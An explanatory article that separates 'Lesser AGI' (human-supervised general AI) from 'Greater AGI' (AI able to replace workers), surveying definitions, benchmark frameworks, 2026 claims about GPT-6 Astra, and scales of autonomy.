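# Lesser AGI and Greater AGI as separate milestones

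## What the two terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning, programming, tracing a fault, and learning an unfamiliar subject. A chess engine is not AGI, however well it plays, because it can do only one kind of task. People use the term for two achievements that may arrive years apart. Lesser AGI is AI that can do most kinds of mental work while humans direct it and check the results. Greater AGI is AI that works without such help and can replace the workers. Both labels are informal and have no established source, but many disagreements over whether AGI has arrived come from the difference between them.

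### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, and that a factory or an army could use for almost any task that would otherwise need a human mind.

The phrase spread by another route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only years later.

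The new name distinguished general systems from "narrow" ones but didn't specify how general a system had to be to qualify. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, and that some systems are just more general than others. *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the word's history, reproduces his early description of AGI, which included a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve new kinds of problem. Nils Nilsson, one of the pioneers of AI, preferred an "employment test" that would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could perform acceptably. A researcher could make great progress towards Goertzel's goal and still score close to zero on Nilsson's test, because a machine might learn many things without being able to do a job acceptably.

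The meaning of AGI has kept changing. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is, two qualities that everyday use runs together. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with language. He and Peter Norvig had already announced its arrival in a 2023 essay, because that year's models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far better from far less text.

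### OpenAI's definition and its three conditions

OpenAI issued a new charter in April 2018, as The Next Web reported in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The charter contains the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

That phrase sets three conditions. The system must cover most of the work that people get paid for, do it with a high degree of autonomy, and do it better than people. A system could meet any one of these without the others. A calculator beats people at arithmetic but can do nothing else. A thermostat runs for years without anyone's attention. A chatbot may answer questions on law, medicine and car repair, but it answers some of them badly and does nothing between requests.

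The gap between breadth and autonomy may already have lasted years. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig judged the models of 2023 to be general. At the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on the future of AI, rejected the claim, noting that the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine. In her view, AI agents surpass human experts on one-shot tasks but do worse on long, open-ended projects because they lag in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right about the 2023 models and Cotra is right about Opus 4.5, breadth came more than two years before the kind of independence that the charter describes. Their standards differ, so the comparison illustrates the gap but does not measure it.

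Each condition is also open to interpretation. "Most" could refer to tasks, occupations or wages. "Humans" could mean average office workers or the best specialists alive, and "outperform" may or may not include cost. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, so a literal reading would also require capable robots.

OpenAI has defined AGI in more than one way. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or paid work. Its agreement with Microsoft needed a definition that lawyers could apply. According to reporting by The Information, cited in *agi (disambiguation)*, the contract puts AGI at the point where OpenAI's systems can reach $100 billion in profits. A company could reach that figure with a very popular assistant that replaced no workers, and could fall short even with a system able to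 replace everyone if competitors undercut its price. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles for the company in April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change in its headline as "Less AGI, more power question".

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the result an "illusion of consensus," in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same term. They also object to the charter's economic criterion, which they say reduces scientific and social questions to what sells. They propose that researchers drop AGI as a goal and pursue several specific goals instead. Splitting the term into two thresholds is a smaller change, and it doesn't address their objection about economic value, since both thresholds concern work.

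In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk* reports that Brockman conceded the term is a "gray, fuzzy thing".

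### The working definitions

Lesser AGI is AI that does most kinds of cognitive work at a competent human level, while people still direct it, check its work or fill gaps.

Greater AGI is AI that does virtually all such work independently, and does it well and cheaply enough that employers could remove the human workers without loss.

"Cognitive work" here means roughly what a person can do at a computer or over the telephone, so neither definition requires robots. "Without loss" means that the organisation's output would not fall in amount or quality if the people left. However capable a system is, it is therefore not Greater AGI if people still add something that the employer would miss.

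Several writers have drawn similar distinctions, and the closest is a table in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an essay on the control of AI. The table grades AGI as weak, partial or full. Weak AGI performs tasks at the average human level, and the examples given are Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, both from 2024. Partial AGI performs most tasks at the level of a human expert "with significant but limited autonomy". Full AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or beyond expert level. Lesser AGI covers most of what the table calls weak and partial AGI. Full AGI is somewhat stricter than Greater AGI because it must equal the top experts at essentially everything, which no human can do, according to the chapter. By contrast, a system could take over the job of an ordinary tax adviser by doing the work only as well as that adviser does.

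*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, also puts competence before independence. Its stages are competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent AGI. Competent AGI works under close supervision, as Lesser AGI may, but within a specific domain. A system confined to one domain would be too narrow to count as Lesser AGI.

Miessler (2026), in *We Are Confusing Two Types of AGI*, draws a different distinction. His "soft AGI" emulates general learning well enough to replace knowledge workers, while his "hard AGI" can actually learn as generally as a human. The working definitions don't depend on how a system gets its ability, so a soft AGI that could replace virtually all knowledge workers would be Greater AGI even if nothing inside it were humanlike. Whether emulation can go that far is an open question. If Cotra is right that weak learning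 on the job holds agents back in long projects, a system may have to become fairly good at real learning before it can replace many people.

### Four invented systems

A program that reads chest X-rays more accurately than any radiologist, and without supervision, might put some people out of work. It would still be neither a Lesser AGI nor a Greater AGI, because reading X-rays is only one of thousands of kinds of task.

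A Lesser AGI can do many kinds of professional work but still needs experts to check it. For example, a law firm, a software company, and a charity might use the same assistant to draft contracts, repair code, summarise clinical trials, and plan fundraising campaigns. Nine times in ten, the result is as good as a competent professional's. The tenth contains a serious mistake but looks just like the others, so someone who knows the subject must read all ten. The firm may need fewer lawyers, since checking a contract usually takes less time than drafting one, but if it dismissed them all, the mistakes would reach its clients. Some would simply call this assistant AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a framework from DeepMind, treats autonomy as separate from breadth and performance.

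Another hypothetical system needs no checking in most of what it does. It can work alone on a project for three weeks and deliver something sound. But it lacks a few essential skills. For example, it might carry nothing over from one project to the next, or fail to recognize when a client's polite email means they are about to leave. If cognitive jobs draw on 100 skills in total, each job needs ten of them picked at random, and the system lacks five, then it has 95% of the skills but can do only about 58% of the jobs from end to end. The other 42% need at least one skill it lacks. Real gaps are not random, though. Remembering what happened last month matters in almost every job, so a system without that one skill might be able to take over very few.

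This lone worker is also only Lesser AGI because people must fill its gaps, even though it is much more independent than the minimum requires. It could still satisfy OpenAI's charter if it outperformed humans at more than half of all paid work, counted task by task. The charter's bar therefore lies between the two thresholds, and how close it is to the upper one depends on how "most" is interpreted.

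The last system can fill any job that a person does remotely. A manager gives it the same introduction as a new employee, and from then on it asks sensible questions, learns the firm's habits, corrects its own errors and costs less than the employee's salary. Forecasters often call such a system a drop-in remote worker. It is Greater AGI if it can do this in virtually every cognitive job. Because price is part of the test, a system that cost $2,000 a day in computing to replace an employee who cost $400 a day would not qualify until computing became cheaper.

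AI can qualify as Greater AGI before any employer has replaced a worker with it. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It separately estimates the time until AI actually does half of those jobs, giving even odds that this takes less than ten years. The large surveys of AI researchers also ask what machines could do, using the terms high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour, but both terms include physical work.

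### Degrees, and what lies beyond

The four systems differ clearly because they are invented examples. Real systems vary by degree on three scales: breadth, or the range of work a system can do at a given standard; independence, or how little direction and correction it needs; and replacement, or how much of a whole job it can take over. Nobody can name the day on which "most kinds of work" becomes true, and "virtually all" might mean 95% or 99%. Progress on the three scales is also uneven. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which AGI Society collects, include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the system has to operate a computer. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but a person who could solve those problems would seldom have trouble operating a computer.

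Some critics think it is a mistake to look for thresholds at all. *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal and had an immediate effect on the world. On this view, no level of AI capability has special significance, and the economic effects depend on further inventions and on slow adoption across industries. The point about adoption applies to both Lesser and Greater AGI. The objection to thresholds is strongest against attempts to put a date on Lesser AGI, which has no sharp boundary. It is weaker against Greater AGI because an employer can test, at least one job at a time, whether output falls when the staff leave.

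Superintelligence lies beyond both thresholds and is AI that exceeds human ability altogether. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes it as more capable at intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans, and *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets the higher bar of outperforming humanity's collective expertise. Greater AGI could do the work of a research institute's staff, while a superintelligence could do work that no institute could, however large. *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that less than four years will separate AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The same post's median estimate for adoption is ten years, so superhuman systems would probably exist before human-level ones had finished spreading through the economy. These are one forecaster's estimates, with wide ranges around them.

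Cotra has proposed a milestone that would be harder to water down: a self-sufficient population of AIs, which could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair power stations, mine quartz and manufacture chips, so the milestone requires robots and factories that Greater AGI does not. It also depends on how widely people have put AI to work in those industries. She thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years, and suspects that many who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd.

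## How broad a system must be, and how good at each task

Lesser AGI has to do most kinds of cognitive work competently, and Greater AGI has to do virtually all of it well. Checking a system against either definition requires deciding which tasks count, how many are enough, and whose performance sets the standard. People who agree on everything a system can do can still disagree by years about the date of AGI because they make these choices differently.

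### Levels of performance

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) tried to make these choices explicit with Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, which has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and it has five levels above "no AI". Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
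|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, the voice assistant | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the grammar checker | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

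From the Competent level upwards, the percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English, and one that writes software is compared with programmers. "Competent" therefore means about as good as a typical practitioner, which in most professions is far better than a typical person.

The other axis classifies a system as either narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. To be rated at a given level, it must reach that level on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they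 rated the models Emerging AGI overall.

Lesser AGI is close to Competent AGI, which Morris and colleagues think fits most existing definitions of AGI. Greater AGI is harder to place. They read OpenAI's charter as setting a threshold for replacing labour, and match it with Exceptional AGI, which requires performance at the 99th percentile. That seems too high a bar for replacing workers, since a system need only do a job as well as the person who holds it now, though it may be a fair reading of the charter's word "outperform". Greater AGI differs from Competent AGI mainly in covering "virtually all" tasks rather than "most", and in its independence, which the framework grades separately.

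Morris and colleagues leave open how many tasks make up "most". They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people have gaps too and still count as generally intelligent. They also note that a critic can show that a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't, whereas testers would need a broad benchmark to which they kept adding new tasks to show that it qualifies. The framework doesn't include such a benchmark.

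### Generality as a matter of degree

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property". They propose five grades instead of a two-way split between narrow and general systems.

A G.1 system masters a single task and can't transfer its skill even to a closely related one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A G.2 system covers a cluster of related tasks, such as those involved in driving a Waymo taxi. A G.3 system works across several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic. They put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Anthropic's later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at this grade. A G.4 system covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and a G.5 system covers all of them. None of their examples reaches either grade.

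Their objection applies to the framework's table more than to its text, because Morris and colleagues also define generality as a range. The grades, for their part, record where a system succeeds but reflect little of how well it performs, so ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a grade although Claude could reason better and operate a computer. The scale is also coarsest where the two thresholds lie. Lesser AGI begins at about G.4 and Greater AGI stops just short of G.5, so a system could go from 51% of cognitive domains to 98% without changing grade.

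Even G.5 is general only by human standards. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that people aren't general intelligences, because there are things no person could learn. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see properly, because the visual cortex evolved to process images whose neighbouring points stay next to each other.

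Any score for generality depends on the list of tasks behind it. Yampolskiy calculates that, averaged over all possible problems, the AI of 2020 was arguably smarter than any individual human. Programs could already translate between hundreds of languages and win most games, which is more than any one person can learn to do. He concedes that this result is controversial, and it assumes that somebody has combined all the programs into one agent. Even if the result is right, it does not show that AI could have replaced office staff in 2020. To be useful for either threshold, a list has to consist of tasks that people do and want done.

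### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and at least as much skill in each. It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built over a century by analysing which test results tend to go together. The paper derives ten domains from this theory, each worth ten points, and counts a system that scores 100 as AGI.

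| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain consists of smaller tests. In mathematics, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth two points each, and GPT-5 earned all ten. To test memory storage, a tester might introduce the system to someone and ask for that person's name the next day, or agree on a new format for balance sheets and check whether the system still follows it later in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on every memory storage test. It also earned none of the four points for not making up facts.

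The total of 57 is less precise than it looks. People mark the tests by hand and may choose their own questions, so two careful testers could get different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. They also say that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered all ten domains, which is more than having a degree, so many graduates would presumably not meet this standard for AGI.

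In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Without scores for 2026 models, it is hard to say how many of the gaps have closed. Memory storage has probably improved least. Engineers usually work around this weakness by giving a model a very large context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and letting it reread everything. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on work that builds on days or weeks of experience.

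### Averages and minimums

A total out of 100 is effectively an average, and averages can mislead. Suppose one system scores 80 in all ten domains, while another scores 100 in eight and 0 in the other two. Both average 80, but the first system's lowest score is 80 and the second's is 0.

For Lesser AGI, the average score is a reasonable guide because people are there to fill the gaps. Suppose a publisher's AI system is perfect except that it can't remember what authors asked for last month and can't judge the look of a page. An editor can take over those two jobs and leave the rest to the system. She might even prefer it to the system that scores 80 everywhere, because she knows exactly where it fails. The system that scores 80 makes mistakes in every kind of task, so she would have to check all of its work.

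A system's average score across domains doesn't show whether the publisher can do without the editor. Nearly every book needs someone to judge its pages. If the system can't do this, the publisher must keep a person who can, even if the system scores perfectly in eight other domains. The lowest score is therefore a better guide than the average for Greater AGI.

A high minimum score isn't always enough, because a score of 80 can mean different things. If the system gets each step right 80% of the time, a project that needs one step from each of the ten domains will succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>) if nobody catches the errors. If the system is better than 80% of skilled adults, it would make a good employee. Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, while *Levels of AGI* defines its levels by percentiles of people, so a benchmark score doesn't show which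 level a system has reached.

An average lets strength in one domain offset weakness in another, so a system that was already good enough at mathematics could raise its average by becoming brilliant at it. Counting the domains in which a system is competent would be closer to the definition of Lesser AGI. A minimum depends on how finely the work is divided. If someone split the ten domains into a thousand small skills, every system would score 0 on something, and so would every human being. That is why Greater AGI has to cover "virtually all" cognitive work rather than literally all of it.

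Levels of AGI uses a rule between these two, which is to take the minimum over most tasks. The rule drops a system's worst results and takes the lowest remaining score. Morris and colleagues declined to specify what percentage counts as "most", and that choice can move the same system from the top of the scale to the bottom. The uneven system rates 100 if "most" means 80% of the domains, because both of its zeros are dropped, but it rates 0 if "most" means 90%, because one zero remains. The even system rates 80 in both cases.

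Real models are uneven too. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the total rose from 27 to 57, but the minimum stayed at 0. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no memory storage could score 90 and still suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, which is an argument for setting a minimum. They distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They do not intend their score to predict how much work AI will automate.

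### Which humans to compare with

"Human level" also depends on which humans are the standard. Most people cannot draft a will or find a fault in a database, so a system that does these things badly still does them better than the median person. Yampolskiy mocks this standard by imagining a company that unveils a human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and explains that most people can't either.

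Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI in 2023, so AGI had arrived by then if the standard is an unskilled person. They judged that no system had yet met the standard of a typical skilled adult. Matching the top 1% in most fields would take longer, and superintelligence longer still. In *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind paper, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) compare superintelligence with large organisations of people, because no single person would be a hard enough test.

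A stricter standard can only delay AGI, and the length of the delay varies greatly by task. In mathematics it may now be small, because GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, and comparing it with an excellent mathematician rather than a typical one makes little difference. But GPT-5 couldn't remember a name overnight, which almost any adult can do, so it would have failed even the most lenient standard. If Greater AGI depends on a system's weakest domain, its date depends mostly on weaknesses like this one. The choice of human matters more for Lesser AGI, because strong and middling domains also count towards it.

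The comparison also depends on whether the human may use tools. Morris and colleagues say a self-driving car should be compared to a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. Likewise, a law firm deciding whether it still needs its lawyers would compare an AI working alone to a lawyer who uses the same AI. Any improvement in the AI may also improve the lawyer's results, so Greater AGI is a harder target than a comparison with an unaided professional would suggest.

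### The claims that AGI has arrived

In their essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared the models of 2023 to be AGI almost entirely because of their breadth. They pointed out that the models could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is essential but reply that a system must also meet a standard of performance. A model that can write code and do mathematics, but not reliably, isn't yet general in a useful sense. Under the working definitions, this counts against calling the 2023 models even Lesser AGI, since they were not competent at most of the tasks they could attempt.

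Nvidia's Jensen Huang has claimed twice in 2026 that AGI already exists. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman so in March, and Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, responded that no one could agree on what that meant. According to R&D World, Huang meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral briefly and then fades away. He also said that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were 0%. His definition requires no breadth, since a program that could only produce hit apps would satisfy it. And if 100,000 agents have no chance of building Nvidia, they could hardly replace the people who did, so Huang seems to have ruled out Greater AGI.

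Huang's announcement of 6 September, which credited Astra, did not define AGI. He wrote that OpenAI had trained the model on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. TechSpot (2026) said that both of the year's announcements sounded like sales talk. The incentive is obvious and is a reason not to take Huang's word for the claim, but the claim could still be true.

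Greg Brockman of OpenAI welcomed the "AGI era" at Astra's launch on 3 September. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so one would expect the evidence to include a test of such work. The blog Tech Trenches (2026) says that OpenAI has such a test but left it out of the launch materials. It also notes that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether it reaches AGI. Under the original agreement, reaching AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, but in April 2026 the two companies changed the terms so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of technological progress.

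On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). This doesn't contradict Brockman, since someone who believed that AGI had arrived might want to slow down for that reason.

### What Astra can do

Astra's most striking result is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation made up of 135 small game-like environments without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is, and then reach it. The score is the square of the ratio of human steps to AI steps, so if a person takes 10 steps, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An AI gets no extra credit for taking fewer steps than a person.

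When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, human testers solved every environment on the first attempt, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. The best AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%. Of the later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and found that the models often understood the immediate effect of a move but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

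Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models. But the higher score seems a fair measure of what Astra can do at its best, since a person playing these games also remembers what she worked out on earlier moves. Both scores are far above 0.43%.

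The result fills a gap in breadth, since earlier models were very bad at learning unfamiliar tasks from scratch. It is much weaker evidence of progress on long-term memory, which GPT-5 lacked. The adapter helps Astra maintain its reasoning within a game, but as Forrester observes, "the learning dies with the run". A system with that limitation would need a lot of supervision, as would an employee who forgot every lesson overnight. ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score on its benchmark would not prove that a system is AGI.

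AGI Society compared Astra with the field's proposed tests of general intelligence. The oldest is Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Others include the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nilsson's employment test. Astra has no result on many of these tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

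The available results are very uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores are hard to convert into a performance level without knowing how skilled people do on the same tasks, since 41.4% could be poor or excellent. ARC-AGI-3 is more informative in this respect because it has a human baseline. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the benchmark's levels.

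AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is relevant to what OpenAI may release next, but it doesn't make Astra more general.

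### Marcus's reply

Marcus objected mainly that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He pointed instead to a test he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they would accept success on eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Requiring eight out of ten tasks tests breadth but allows gaps. If the tasks corresponded to the ten domains in the earlier example, the system with eight perfect scores and two zeros would pass, even though it couldn't take over any job that depends on the two tasks it failed. This makes the test suitable for Lesser AGI, at least in its form.

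Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but in his reply to Huang he turned to the ten tasks, several of which Forrester thinks are closer to superintelligence. The accusation has some merit. An earlier list by Marcus, which Morris and colleagues discuss, includes writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and hardly any well-educated adult could do that. But returning to the paper's standard would not prove Huang right, because nobody has published a ten-domain score for Astra. If its long-term memory is still as poor as Forrester's account implies, it can't score anywhere near 100.

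Forrester judges that AGI is here but "just barely competent", based on its ability to learn, collaborate and build tools. Astra wrote its own software libraries during a game without being told to, which Forrester counts as tool-building. Collaboration is the weakest of the three abilities, because today's models don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months. Forrester makes a more careful case than Huang or Brockman by at least stating the criteria. But success in a set of puzzle games is weak evidence of breadth, and Forrester agrees that the system still needs close supervision.

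Astra may well be a Lesser AGI on the published evidence. It does several very different kinds of cognitive work, some at a level few people can match. The question remains open because the evidence includes no comparison with skilled adults across most kinds of work. None of the claims comes close to establishing Greater AGI. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated with AI, but still describe human-level AGI as a goal that may be reachable "within the next decade or less".

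## How much human direction and checking remains

A system can match skilled adults at most cognitive work and still need someone to choose its tasks, correct it partway through and read whatever it produces. A system that needs all of this help can still count as Lesser AGI, but Greater AGI has to work without it. The amount of help is difficult to measure, partly because people use "autonomy" to mean three different things.

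### Ability, permission and goals

An AI system's ability to work alone is separate from its permission to do so, and it can have either without the other. A company might require a person to approve every payment that a faultless bookkeeping program proposes, or let a bad program pay invoices unchecked. Similarly, a junior surgeon may be able to take out an appendix alone long before her hospital allows it.

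Working without supervision is different from choosing one's own goals. An accountant who needs no supervision still works on the accounts her firm gives her. If she dropped them to study astronomy, she would be more autonomous in one sense, but she would no longer be useful to the firm.

Greater AGI requires only the ability to work without human supervision. A system with that ability qualifies even if people still supervise it, and it needs no goals beyond those in its instructions.

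### From tool to agent

Besides its levels of performance, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* has a scale for how people and AI divide the work.

| Level | Who does what | Example | General system likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates the dull parts | Grammar checker | None (narrow AI is enough) |
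| 2. Consultant | AI does a substantial part, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents | Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | A person and an AI work as equals and settle goals together | Training with a chess program | Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does some subtasks | Predicting protein shapes for research | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | AI works with full autonomy | Personal assistant that acts alone (none in 2023) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

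The last column is a prediction about what will work well. Morris and colleagues stress that greater capability makes new arrangements possible but doesn't determine which one people choose. The owner of an Expert AGI might use it only as a consultant, and a school might ban AI from its exams however good it became.

Lesser AGI fits the collaborator and expert levels, where people still share or guide the work. Greater AGI must be able to work as an agent. Morris and colleagues tie full autonomy to Exceptional AGI, but many payroll clerks of average skill work all day without supervision, largely because they know which cases to take to someone else.

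Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI will also know when to ask for help, so asking for help is compatible with independence. The system's independence depends on who has to notice that it needs help. If it reliably flags the difficult cases, people can ignore the rest, but otherwise someone must watch every case, including those it would have handled well.

Anthony Aguirre sets a stricter standard in *What are AGI and superintelligence?* Full AGI, the highest of his three grades, must work "autonomously and with no needed help or oversight", even when it runs a company. He compares using a merely human-competitive system to having a smart but limited temporary worker.

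A company could still supervise a full AGI out of caution, because Aguirre's standard covers only oversight that is "needed". But few human employees would meet that standard if it were taken literally. Banks ask for a second signature on large payments, and newspapers employ editors to read what good reporters write. A more reasonable standard is that Greater AGI need no more oversight than a competent person in the same job. The second signature could come from another AI, provided the two systems didn't tend to make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model probably would.

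Some scales continue beyond human-level work. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) names three levels of AGI: Embryonic, Superhuman and Ultimate. A system at the top of such a scale might improve itself without people. Greater AGI would probably be able to do this, since designing better AI is cognitive work, but it would also need permission to use the computers needed to train a successor. Whether it would start without being told to would depend on its goals. A system that did every office job unaided but never improved itself would still be Greater AGI.

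### Independence as a length of time

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposes a scale for AI based on time, much as managers often judge a new employee's independence by how long they can leave her alone. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The limit applies only to the experts. The AI can run for any length of time or use any number of copies of itself.

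A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short text or blur part of a photograph. A one-hour AGI would sit exams, diagnose patients and give legal opinions, and a one-day AGI would negotiate business deals and develop new apps. A one-month AGI could found a company or supervise a large project. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because almost any longer project divides into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

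The scale gives a rough idea of how much direction a system needs. A one-hour AGI could do many of the tasks in a lawsuit, but a lawyer would have to divide the case into hour-long pieces and fit the results together. With a one-month AGI, she might set the strategy and check in every few weeks.

In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He expected longer tasks to be harder because even people struggle to stay coherent over time, and because the longer a model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training a model on tasks that take months also takes more computing power and time.

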